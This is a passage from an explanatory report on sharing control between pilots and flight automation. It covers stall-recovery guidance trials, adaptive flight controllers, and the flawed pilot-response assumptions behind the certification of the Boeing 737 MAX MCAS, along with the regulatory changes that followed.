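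Thirty commercial pilots and ten research test pilots tried the system in a large moving simulator that behaved like a Boeing 757. Each pilot flew 24 recoveries, three with guidance and three without for each of four kinds of stall. They had a short briefing but no practice with the cues. Half the pilots used a version of the guidance that called for an initial dive to about 20° nose down at high altitude, and half used one that called for only about 7°.

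The steep version made a large difference in the high-altitude stall, where the aircraft was sensitive in pitch and pilots tended to raise the nose too soon:

| First attempt at high altitude | Pilots who avoided a second stall warning |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 1 of 20 |
| Steep guidance | 17 of 20 |

The gentler version of the guidance reduced the number of warnings somewhat, but as many pilots stalled again as without guidance. Aircraft lost about 500 feet less height with it than with the steep version, but that advantage does not make up for a second stall.

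Practice explains some of the improvement. Half the pilots in the steep group had already flown this stall without guidance, while the unguided comparison group was flying it for the first time. But even if all ten practised pilots succeeded, at least seven of the ten unpractised ones must have too, which is still far better than 1 in 20. By their third attempt without guidance, none of the pilots stalled again, although they kept a smaller margin than pilots who had the cues.

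When the researchers trimmed the aircraft too far nose-up before the stall, guidance helped pilots limit thrust but made another full stall more likely. With the thrust cue, pilots were about three times as likely to keep thrust below half, and the elevator spent much less time near its limit. Without guidance, 10 of 19 pilots had more than one further stall warning on their first attempt, but only three of those ten stalled fully again. With guidance, about as many had repeated warnings, and nearly all of them stalled fully again, possibly because the extra cue drew their eyes away from pitch. Schuet and colleagues call this trade-off unacceptable.

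#### Line pilots and test pilots

The commercial pilots in the experiment reported 5,000 to more than 28,000 flight hours, and the test pilots reported 1,800 to 10,000. Schuet and colleagues combined the two groups' recoveries in their results, so the results do not show whether the commercial pilots gained more from the guidance.

Only the test pilots gave Cooper-Harper ratings. In the high-altitude stall, six of the ten rated the pitch guidance satisfactory without improvement. The two worst ratings came from pilots using the gentler version. One said it encouraged oscillation, and the other said it was hard to follow without overshooting into another stall. Ratings for the thrust cue in the badly trimmed aircraft varied widely. Two of the test pilots already knew the system because they had helped refine it three months earlier.

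Across both groups, 22 of the 40 pilots found something about the guidance counter-intuitive or contrary to their training. Some did not expect it to lower the nose so far, and some did not expect to have to reduce thrust. Airlines also train pilots to ignore the flight director during a stall recovery, so an airline that adopted such a system would have to teach crews when to trust the flight director again.

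#### Following a false airspeed

The software assumed that its sensors were working, which can be dangerous. As an Icelandair Boeing 757 climbed to 37,000 feet in 2002, the captain's airspeed reading rose falsely, and the autopilot, which used that reading, raised the nose to slow down. The first officer's instruments and the standby ones showed that the aircraft was actually losing speed, but the first officer doubted them and gave control to the captain. The aircraft stalled and lost more than 7,000 feet before the crew recovered.

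Guidance based on the same reading would have indicated the same mistaken climb, and a pilot trained to follow it closely would have been in more danger than one who ignored it. Schuet and colleagues suggest estimating airspeed from satellite positioning and the wing-angle sensors when the normal measurement fails. Their tests also left out distraction, and every pilot knew a stall was coming, so the results show that pilots can follow the cues easily but not whether a surprised crew would notice them.

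### A controller that adjusts itself

Input limits and guidance cues leave the aircraft's response to the stick largely unchanged. An adaptive controller changes its settings in flight to keep that response the same after damage or a failure. It compares the aircraft's response with that of a reference model, which calculates how a healthy aircraft would respond to the same command, and adjusts its settings until the two match.

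A simplified version of one of the update laws in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* shows how this works. Suppose the pilot commands a roll rate r, and the controller multiplies it by a gain k before sending it to the control surfaces. The error e is the actual roll rate minus the rate the reference model predicts. The gain then changes at this rate:

dk/dt = −γ · r · e

The constant γ sets how fast the controller adapts. In a healthy aircraft, k is 1 and the error is zero, so k does not change. If damage halves the effect of the control surfaces while the pilot is commanding 10° per second, the aircraft rolls at only 5° per second, so e is −5. With γ at 0.01, k initially rises at 0.5 per second. As the response improves, the error shrinks and k settles at 2, which makes up for the damage.

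A pilot adapts as well. An experienced pilot who feels a weak response may immediately move the stick twice as far. The controller cannot distinguish this compensation from a request for a faster roll. The table shows the resulting roll rates for a pilot who wants 10° per second throughout. It ignores the aircraft's own lag.

| Time after the damage | Pilot keeps the normal input | Pilot doubles the input |
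|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5°/s | 10°/s |
| 0.5 s | 6.1°/s | 16.3°/s |
| 1 s | 7.0°/s | 18.6°/s |
| 2 s | 8.2°/s | 19.8°/s |

The pilot's correction works at first, but the controller's correction then multiplies it, and the aircraft rolls twice as fast as intended. The controller also adapts four times as quickly, because both r and e have doubled. The loop's gain is now twice its normal value, which exceeds the typical gain margin of about 1.5. If the pilot reverses the stick to stop the roll, that input also has twice the expected effect.

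Bad sensor data can cause the same problem in an undamaged aircraft. If the roll-rate sensor reads half the true value, the controller raises k to 2 to correct an error that does not exist. The aircraft then rolls at 20° per second when the pilot asks for 10.

### Adaptive controllers in flight

NASA studied this interaction in flight in 2006, using a modified F-15 with neural network software that learned from the aircraft's responses and altered the control gains as it flew. Researchers simulated failures through the flight control system while the network adapted. This kind of controller is hard to certify because engineers have to show that it will behave safely whatever it learns.

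NASA therefore tried simpler controllers on a modified F/A-18 fighter. In ten research flights in 2011, the controllers adapted to simulated failures and damage and improved handling about as much as the F-15's much more complex neural network had. The simpler update law made the software easier to check, but the pilot and the controller were still both adapting in the same loop. The flights revealed several ways in which the two could work against each other, and the engineers identified design changes to address them.

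A later experiment raised the question of whether an adaptive controller should keep adapting after a person takes over. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* describes tests of prototype software for NASA's Space Launch System rocket on a piloted F/A-18, which the researchers programmed to respond in pitch like the rocket. The pilot's stick commands replaced those of the automatic guidance, and needles on an instrument showed the error in pitch rate.

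When the pilot takes over, neither continuing nor stopping adaptation is obviously safe. If adaptation continues, the controller may multiply the pilot's corrections. If it stops and the gain returns to its original value, the vehicle's response changes at that moment. Freezing the gain avoids this change but leaves the pilot without help if the damage gets worse.

Systems Technology, Inc. (STI), a US engineering company, developed SAFE-Cue to manage this conflict. The system extends the idea behind Smart-Cue to aircraft with adaptive controllers. When there is a risk of oscillation, it reduces the effect of stick movements and applies a force to the stick so that the pilot knows it is active. The force matters because without it, a pilot might react to the aircraft's weaker response by moving the stick further. STI's *Flight Test Evaluations of SAFE-Cue* reports successful trials by test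 pilots from NASA, Calspan and Boeing in a Learjet that can imitate other aircraft.

Another adaptive design, called an L1 controller, separates how fast the software learns from how fast it moves the control surfaces. After two days of tests above 10,000 feet, the evaluation team used it for eight touch-and-go landings, with and without simulated failures. These flights are stronger evidence than a simulator study because landing demands high pilot gain, but the pilots were trained evaluators who knew what they were testing.

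More recently, Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew an adaptive system on a full-scale aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes software that corrects the aircraft's basic control system in flight, so engineers do not have to ground it between tests to make changes. The company presents this mainly as a way to develop aircraft faster and more cheaply, which is a different benefit from helping a line pilot cope with damage. A test pilot is also well placed to accept an aircraft whose response changes during a flight.

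In its 2025 framework, the FAA expects machine learning to speed up the automation of flying tasks. It also asks designers to make a system's behaviour predictable and unambiguous to the pilot without hiding the underlying complexity. Adaptive control makes this difficult because, when it works, a damaged aircraft feels normal, which helps the pilot fly it but also conceals how little control is left.

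### Sharing control according to what is left

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* proposes measuring that remaining control and using it to decide what the pilot should do. The paper calls it capacity for manoeuvre. For a single control surface, the instantaneous reserve is:

reserve = 1 − |u| / umax

Here u is the surface's position and umax is its limit. An elevator at three-quarters of its limit has a reserve of 25%, and one at its limit has none. The researchers tested two ways of using this measure. In one, the pilot takes over from a simple autopilot. In the other, an adaptive autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts one of its settings.

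#### The pilot takes over

Fifteen people, mostly university students, took part in the main takeover experiment. One was an airline pilot and flight instructor with 2,600 flight hours. Participants used a laptop and a games joystick to keep a ball, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a circle that moved up and down. An autopilot did this until the simulated aircraft suddenly became more sluggish and gained a 0.2-second delay. A sound then signaled the participant to take over.

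The researchers compared playing the sound immediately after the failure, 5.5 seconds after it, and when the reserve began to change abnormally fast, defined as three standard deviations from the average rate of change. In this case, the reserve reached that threshold 1.1 seconds after the failure. Participants reacted to the sound in about a second in all three conditions.

| When the alert sounded | Tracking error | Increase in error around the failure |
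|---|---|---|
| No takeover, autopilot only | 478 | Not reported |
| After 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 s, based on the reserve | 348 | 26 |

Handing over control helped, but less so after a long delay. The reserve-based alert gave a smoother handover than the immediate alert, though their overall error did not differ significantly. The last column compares the error in the ten seconds after the failure with the error in the ten seconds before it. In a milder failure with only three participants, the reserve-based handover was no smoother than the others.

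The experiment tested the timing of an alert rather than a pilot's ability to judge the reserve, which participants could not see. The sound removed the need to detect the failure, and participants had practised taking over and knew that they would have to. A line pilot in cruise could take much longer than a second to notice the alarm and work out what had changed. The autopilot was also a basic one with fixed settings, so outperforming it does not show that a person would outperform an adaptive one.

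#### The pilot sets a parameter

In the other arrangement, the participant never steered. An adaptive autopilot flew a simulated F-16 fighter, and the participant used the joystick's throttle lever to set a number called μ, from 1 to 20. This number determined how strongly the autopilot avoided using the last quarter of the control surfaces' travel. Once the autopilot's calculated command, uad, exceeded 75% of the limit, it sent this reduced command instead:

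command = (uad + μ × 75%) / (1 + μ)

Suppose the autopilot calculates that it needs 115% of the available travel, which is impossible:

| Setting of μ | Command sent | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reduction) | 115%, so the surface reaches its limit | None |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 83% | 17% |
| 20 | 77% | 23% |

A higher setting keeps more control in reserve for the next gust or failure, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely. The autopilot relaxes its reference model to match, so it does not keep correcting the error that the setting allows. The pilot judges how much accuracy to give up for this reserve.

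Ten people from the takeover experiment tried this. During training, the researchers taught them suitable settings for failures of different severity. In the test, the control surfaces' effectiveness dropped to 20% of normal and later to 15%. A sound and a coloured line marked each failure. The screen showed the remaining reserve, the tracking error and how far the autopilot had relaxed its goals.

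With the participants' settings, altitude error after the failures rose about a twentieth as much as with the same autopilot and μ fixed at 50. The aircraft also kept more control in reserve. But 50 was well outside the range participants could choose, so this does not show that a person does better than a sensible fixed setting. A fairer comparison would be with an autopilot that, when a failure occurred, automatically applied the values the researchers had taught the participants. Two other autopilots did much worse, but they were already tracking far less accurately before the failures.

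The paper also compares a "situation aware" pilot, who tells the autopilot how severe the failure is, with an unaware one, who does not. The computer, not the participants, supplied this estimate, with an error of 0.2, which was as large as the remaining effectiveness. The researchers then reran the participants' μ settings without the estimate. Tracking was better with it, which suggests that even rough information about damage helps an adaptive autopilot. It is still unknown whether a pilot could provide that information under pressure.

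The two arrangements would probably suit different people. Taking over by hand requires recent flying practice and happens just when the aircraft has become harder to fly. Setting μ needs little manual skill, and students learned it in a short session, but it requires understanding a trade-off that ordinary flight training does not teach. The paper does not report the airline pilot's results separately, so it offers no evidence on how experience affects either task.

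A false sensor reading could mislead the pilot in both. If the autopilot corrects a nonexistent error, it uses up control travel, and the reserve falls much as it would after real damage. The pilot might then take over from the autopilot, or tell it to fly less accurately, even though the aircraft is undamaged.

### A tool or a teammate

Regulators disagree about whether to describe this kind of shared control as teamwork. The FAA's 2025 framework describes automation as a tool, not a person, and asks designers, pilots and operators to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant". The FAA's concern is that treating a system as a person can give people a wrong mental model of what it can do. It applies the same principle to artificial intelligence, which it regards as a form of automation. The FAA does call one category of automation "assistive", which is close to "assistant", but the term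 describes what the function does for a task, not a role in the crew.

EASA's classification of artificial intelligence places human-AI teaming between assistance to a person and advanced automation. It divides teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the user towards the user's own goal, with tasks allocated in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system work towards a shared goal and can reallocate tasks as the situation changes. EASA makes these distinctions because each kind of interaction needs different safeguards. Collaboration, for example, requires the person and the system to communicate well and share an understanding of the situation.

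The adaptive F-16 autopilot shows why both concerns are reasonable. The pilot and the software depended on each other, and the pilot needed a clear display of the remaining control to choose a good setting. EASA's classification is meant to identify requirements of this kind. But the autopilot would have accepted a setting of 1 or 20, however badly it suited the damage. A human co-pilot might question a bad setting, and a pilot who thinks of the autopilot as a teammate could wrongly expect it to do the same.

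## The pilot response that certification assumes, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers routinely count on pilots to correct the automation's failures. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show how serious each possible failure would be, and that assessment often depends on how quickly the manufacturer assumes the pilot will act. This assumption was wrong for one function on the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

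### How an assumption becomes a reliability target

The manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what can fail and classes each failure by the severity of its effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, sets stricter limits on how often a failure may happen as its effects get worse:

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
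|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly less safety margin or more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much less safety margin, or so much work that the crew may not perform reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

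The one-in-a-billion figure originated with Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours.

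How a fault that pushes an airliner's nose down is classified depends on the pilot's response. The failure is major if the pilot stops it within a few seconds, because the crew has only a brief increase in workload, and catastrophic if the pilot doesn't, because the aircraft may crash. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the limit for major failures would allow 30 such faults a year, while the limit for catastrophic failures would allow one every 333 years. A single sensor may be enough for a system whose failure would be major, but a system whose failure would be catastrophic needs some form of backup.

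The analysis counts the pilots' response either fully or not at all. If the crew can recognise the failure and the necessary actions don't overload them, the manufacturer may assume they will correct it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error.

If the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in ten fails to stop it, it will cause a crash about once in a million flight hours. That rate is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to stop the fault.

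### Where the four seconds came from

FAA guidance for test flights divides a pilot's response into recognition time, which is the time to notice and identify a failure, and reaction time, which is the further time to begin the correct action. After a deliberately introduced malfunction, the test pilot waits at least 1 second for recognition and then 1 to 3 seconds for reaction, depending on the phase of flight, so that engineers can see how far the aircraft strays before the recovery begins.

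*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, cites the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that examined the certification of the 737 MAX. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to assume an airline pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds, the longest total response time in the test guidance. But that guidance is meant for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming.

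The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no studies to support the FAA's assumed pilot response times. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second.

Published measurements of pilot response times are scarce, partly because manufacturers keep their own data private. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes a series of simulator studies on one aircraft in the early 1980s. When an alert called for immediate action, pilots took 8 to 11 seconds to begin responding: 2 to 3 to detect the alert, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to start doing it.

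Pilots respond faster when the system makes the decision for them. A collision-avoidance system commands the pilot to climb or descend, and in an early simulation pilots moved the controls 1 to 7 seconds after the command. They took less than 2 seconds with a later prototype that alerted them to the other aircraft 40 seconds before the command. The FAA's model of these manoeuvres allows 5 seconds.

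Other figures are longer, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| Situation | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FAA test guidance | Failure to first corrective action | 2–4 s |
| Collision-avoidance command | Command to control input | 1–7 s |
| Alert needing immediate action | Alert to first action | 8–11 s |
| Runaway trim in Beringer and Harris's light-aircraft simulator | Failure to pulling the circuit breaker | 16 s (median) |
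| Dehais and colleagues' "impossible descent" | Time to a correct response, for the 7 of 16 pilots who managed it | 18 s (mean) |
| Loss of thrust after a bird strike | NTSB's allowance for recognising the damage and choosing a plan | 35 s |

The last figure comes from the investigation of the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, and the NTSB cited no data for it. Only the first three rows concern the start of a response, so they are the fairest comparison. Cardosi and colleagues warn that results from one group of pilots don't apply directly to all pilots, and that pilots perform at their best in a simulator.

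Even so, 4 seconds seems reasonable only for a pilot who gets a clear instruction, because it leaves little time to work out what has failed.

### A nose-down command that came back

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. While designing it, Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes Boeing's remedy, which included aerodynamic changes and a stability augmentation function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

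MCAS worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to trim the nose down, and it moved the stabiliser back when the angle fell. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still above the threshold 5 seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

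The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on each flight, alternating between the two, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose did not change it, so MCAS kept reactivating.

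Small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections could then add up. If the pilot removes only three-quarters of each nose-down input before the next one begins, the stabiliser is out of position by one full input after four inputs, even though the pilot has responded every time.

Boeing's staff had raised both weaknesses. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against the trim switches, another engineer wrote that a pilot countering MCAS could gradually end up badly out of trim, but the engineer did not think this was a safety issue.

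Participants in a meeting that month decided that a falsely high angle-of-attack reading did not justify a redesign, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to it. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. Indonesian investigators found in a 737 MAX simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

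### Why Boeing rated the failure "major"

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions when it assessed MCAS in a simulator:

1. Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to relieve any heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight condition.
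4. The crew follows the memorised procedures it has trained for.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and the assumptions matched FAA rules and guidance. The third assumption closely follows the wording of an FAA flight test guide.

On this basis, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS input, even at full strength, as "major" in normal flight. It reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier, and could level the aircraft with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the nose-down trim was continuous, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which was to hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and automatic thrust, cut power to the trim motor with two switches, and trim by hand.

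MCAS stopped by itself after about 10 seconds, and also whenever the pilot used the trim switches. A pilot expecting a runaway to be continuous might therefore think the problem had gone away.

To test pilots' responses, Boeing moved the simulator's stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement, so the pilots met only some of the symptoms:

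| What the crew would notice | Boeing's simulator test | The two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker warning of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

The symptoms missing from Boeing's test matter because they point to other problems. A stick shaker suggests a stall, and disagreeing airspeeds suggest the unreliable airspeed procedure. A pilot who responds to either of these first may be slow to use the trim switches. The moving stabiliser was the only problem in Boeing's test, so the test left out most of the decision-making that took up over half the time in the 1980s studies.

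The regulations already required manufacturers to analyse the warnings a crew would get, the action the crew would need to take and their ability to detect the fault. Even so, an unfinished FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the rules.

### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had some evidence that the response time it assumed was optimistic. By the start of November 2012, two of its pilots had tried an MCAS failure in a simulator during a wind-up turn, a turn that the pilot steadily tightens. One recognised the failure and reacted in about 4 seconds, helped by good teamwork. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches and called the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft went too fast to recover.

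An engineer then asked colleagues whether to treat the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise it in time. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the faster pilot replied that the question needed more analysis.

Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded the slow response. They described a 4-second reaction as typical, and the failure as hazardous in that manoeuvre, or catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about it, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the documents with the agency. The MAX's former chief project engineer told the committee's staff that he had learned of the slow response only while preparing for their interview.

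One slow pilot out of two can't establish how often airline crews would be slow. A wind-up turn is also more demanding than ordinary airline flying, and the trial took place before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. But the design depended on slow responses being extremely rare. If only one crew in 10,000 were too slow, the chance that at least one of two crews would be too slow is about 1 in 5,000.

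Simulator trials can expose a bad assumption about pilots, but running more of them could not have shown that crews were reliable enough to substitute for a second sensor. To be 95% confident that fewer than one crew in 10,000 fails, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

### Three crews and the same fault

Between October 2018 and March 2019, three airline crews experienced the failure in flight. The NTSB compared the three flights using the preliminary accident reports. On all three, the left sensor read much too high from around take-off, the captain's stick shaker operated, and the left airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the right. MCAS made its first input after the crew retracted the flaps.

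| Flight | Error in the left sensor | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several inputs, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 inputs with the trim switches | Crashed, 189 killed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Used the cutout switches while still out of trim, then restored power | Crashed, 157 killed |

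The first crew noticed only after several inputs that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim, then in effect tested the diagnosis by moving them back to normal. The problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut the power again, and the crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. They worked through three checklists during the flight.

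On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew encountered the same fault. The pilots countered the first two inputs and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, but the crew had not been told this, since Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. When they retracted the flaps, the inputs resumed and continued for six minutes. The pilots countered each one until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

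The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and gave instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

On flight 302, the first MCAS input lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began trimming the nose back up about 3 seconds after it ended. This was about 12 seconds after the stabiliser started to move, three times the assumed response time, although the captain may already have been pulling on the column. The captain reversed only part of the first input, and MCAS trimmed the nose down again 5 seconds after that correction. The captain fully reversed the second input, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

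The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the procedure required. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The force of the air on the stabiliser made the manual trim wheel hard to turn. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, which means power to the electric trim was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time.

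No crew performed the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first input, although Boeing had assumed they would. The order of the steps also mattered more than the procedure made clear. A crew could fly on if they trimmed the aircraft fully before cutting power to the electric trim, but if they cut it first, they might not have the strength to correct the trim by hand afterwards.

### Whether the crews should have recovered

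Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crews' performance. In their 2019 final report on Lion Air 610, Indonesian investigators criticised the use of a single sensor, in a passage that the House committee quotes. Among the contributing factors, they also listed maintenance errors and weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication.

Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-made, agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause. But it argued in its published comments that the crew's inadequate use of the electric trim and poor control of thrust were also part of it. In its view, a crew that managed the event properly under the existing procedures could have recovered.

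Good evidence supports the American position. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely without the instructions the FAA later issued. The Ethiopian crew had those instructions, and its trim switches worked whenever they had power. High thrust also made the aircraft faster, which increased the load on the stabiliser and made the manual trim wheel harder to turn.

The FAA's order after the first accident did not mention MCAS by name, and it relied on pilots making the same quick diagnosis that the accident had called into question. Aviation Week reports that Boeing and the FAA had by then decided that the software needed changing, but did not think the risk justified further action in the meantime. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches despite a stick shaker and several other warnings, but got wrong a detail of timing and trim that Boeing's test had given nobody a reason to study.

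The American argument shows that the aircraft was recoverable, but to justify relying on a single sensor, Boeing needed to show that almost every crew would recover. Only one of the three crews that faced the failure in service did, which is far too few even allowing for poor training at particular airlines. The NTSB itself made a similar point about certification in its 2019 report, noting that experts generally want systems designed to limit the consequences of human error. Better training could have saved either flight, but classifying the failure as "major" would still have been wrong.

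### What regulators changed

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with every alert a crew might face, and change the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified large aeroplanes |
| A-19-12 | Alert other countries' regulators to the problem |
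| A-19-13 | Develop sound methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into the rules and re-examine the existing assumptions |
| A-19-15 | Set design standards for systems that help pilots identify the most important failure |
| A-19-16 | Require such systems on large aeroplanes |

JATR called for assumed pilot response times to be based on scientific studies that account for surprise and conditions in service. It also asked the FAA to review a rule on out-of-trim flight that uses a fixed 3-second period.

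The first changes were to the MAX itself, which the FAA cleared to fly again in November 2020. Its new MCAS software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. The new software makes safety depend much less on how quickly the pilot responds, so it is a stronger remedy than assuming a longer response time would have been.

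#### The 2020 certification act

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 115 told the FAA to require a new safety assessment, using realistic pilot response times, for each significant change to an existing airliner design. Section 128 required manufacturers to include airline pilots of varying experience in their operational evaluations.

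Section 119, which went furthest, bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times that are backed by test data, analysis or another technical method and reflect the scientific consensus. But the ban starts only on the day after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review.

The research has moved slowly. *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (Abbott, 2021) reported in February 2021 that the FAA was starting to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. The FAA also committed to evaluating its rules on how people and machines interact (FAA, 2022). A special committee had urged the agency to consider errors in manual flying and to test multiple failures against the skills expected of crews.

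Three years after Abbott's presentation, Cardosi and colleagues still found no valid method or data source for reliably predicting what pilots will do in service. They suggested mining the safety reports and flight data that airlines already share with the FAA, after removing anything that could identify the pilots.

#### The 2024 rule and guidance

The FAA revised its system safety rule in August 2024 and replaced guidance that dated from 1988. Under the new circular, AC 25.1309-1B, manufacturers that rely on a crew's response have to check that the aircraft gives the indication the crew needs in every relevant situation, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time. They also have to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. Crew action may reduce a failure's severity class, but manufacturers should not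 use it in place of proper design.

Applying these checks to the original MCAS would have made Boeing's test much harder to defend. An engineer who asked what would happen if the pilots did not respond promptly would have found that one faulty sensor could cause a crash. The circular also notes that the number of failures a crew faces may affect its performance, which Boeing's simulator test did not take into account.

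The circular still leaves room for a similar mistake. It describes one acceptable way to comply, so a manufacturer may propose another. Specialists can review the crew's tasks on paper, and in complex cases their conclusions "may need to be confirmed" by a simulator or flight test. The sections on crew action don't replace the old 4-second figure with another number or specify how many pilots a manufacturer should test. If the specialists decide that the failure is recognisable and the workload acceptable, the analysis can again treat the pilot's correction as certain.

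A single new response time would probably not solve this, because it would be too long for some failures and too short for others. Measured times range from under 2 seconds to more than 10, depending mostly on how much the pilot has to work out. GAMA recommends that industry develop a method for demonstrating a realistic time for each failure, using representative pilots and allowing for surprise.

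The European regulator, EASA, has concentrated on how manufacturers study crew behaviour. In 2022, it issued a certification memorandum on human factors in functional hazard assessments, which covers assumptions about how crews respond. That November, it also proposed changes to its cockpit equipment rule and the accompanying guidance.

By the end of 2024, the FAA had adopted the principle that a manufacturer must justify the pilot response it assumes, but not the standard method for doing so that A-19-13 had requested. In September 2025, the FAA's framework for automation still listed the range of pilot behaviour as missing from traditional failure assessments. The quality of the evidence for an assumed response depends on which pilots a manufacturer tests and whether those pilots know what is about to fail.

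## Testing representative pilots with failures they do not expect

Suppose a manufacturer is designing an airliner in which a failed sensor can make the automatic trim push the nose down. To find out how many airline crews would stop the trim in time, it needs to test ordinary crews without warning them, because test pilots who know the failure is coming can't show how unwarned crews would respond. A convincing trial takes far more crews than manufacturers and regulators usually test.

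### Choosing the pilots

The organisers first describe the people who will fly the aircraft, including their licences, flight hours, previous aircraft types, languages and airline training. They then recruit representative pilots, whose training and experience match that description.

In its 2023 review of the 737 MAX reports, GAMA pointed out that manufacturers could assume a "qualified flightcrew" without defining one, and it called for an industry method of choosing representative pilots. It published such a method in 2025. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* recommends including some pilots who have barely enough hours to fly the type and some with more than 3,000. It also suggests a mix of captains and first officers and, where feasible, two or three language or cultural backgrounds. Both pilots in a crew should come from the same airline,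 so that conflicting procedures don't affect the results.

For certification tests, GAMA prefers airline pilots, then the manufacturer's customer support and production pilots, and lastly development test pilots. Participants should be "naïve", meaning that they have not seen the test plan, helped to develop the system or, if the whole aircraft is new, flown it.

GAMA also expects participants to hold at least a commercial pilot certificate. That suits airliner trials, but a trial of a simplified aircraft for sport pilots would have to recruit people with only a sport pilot's training.

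### Training and a cover story

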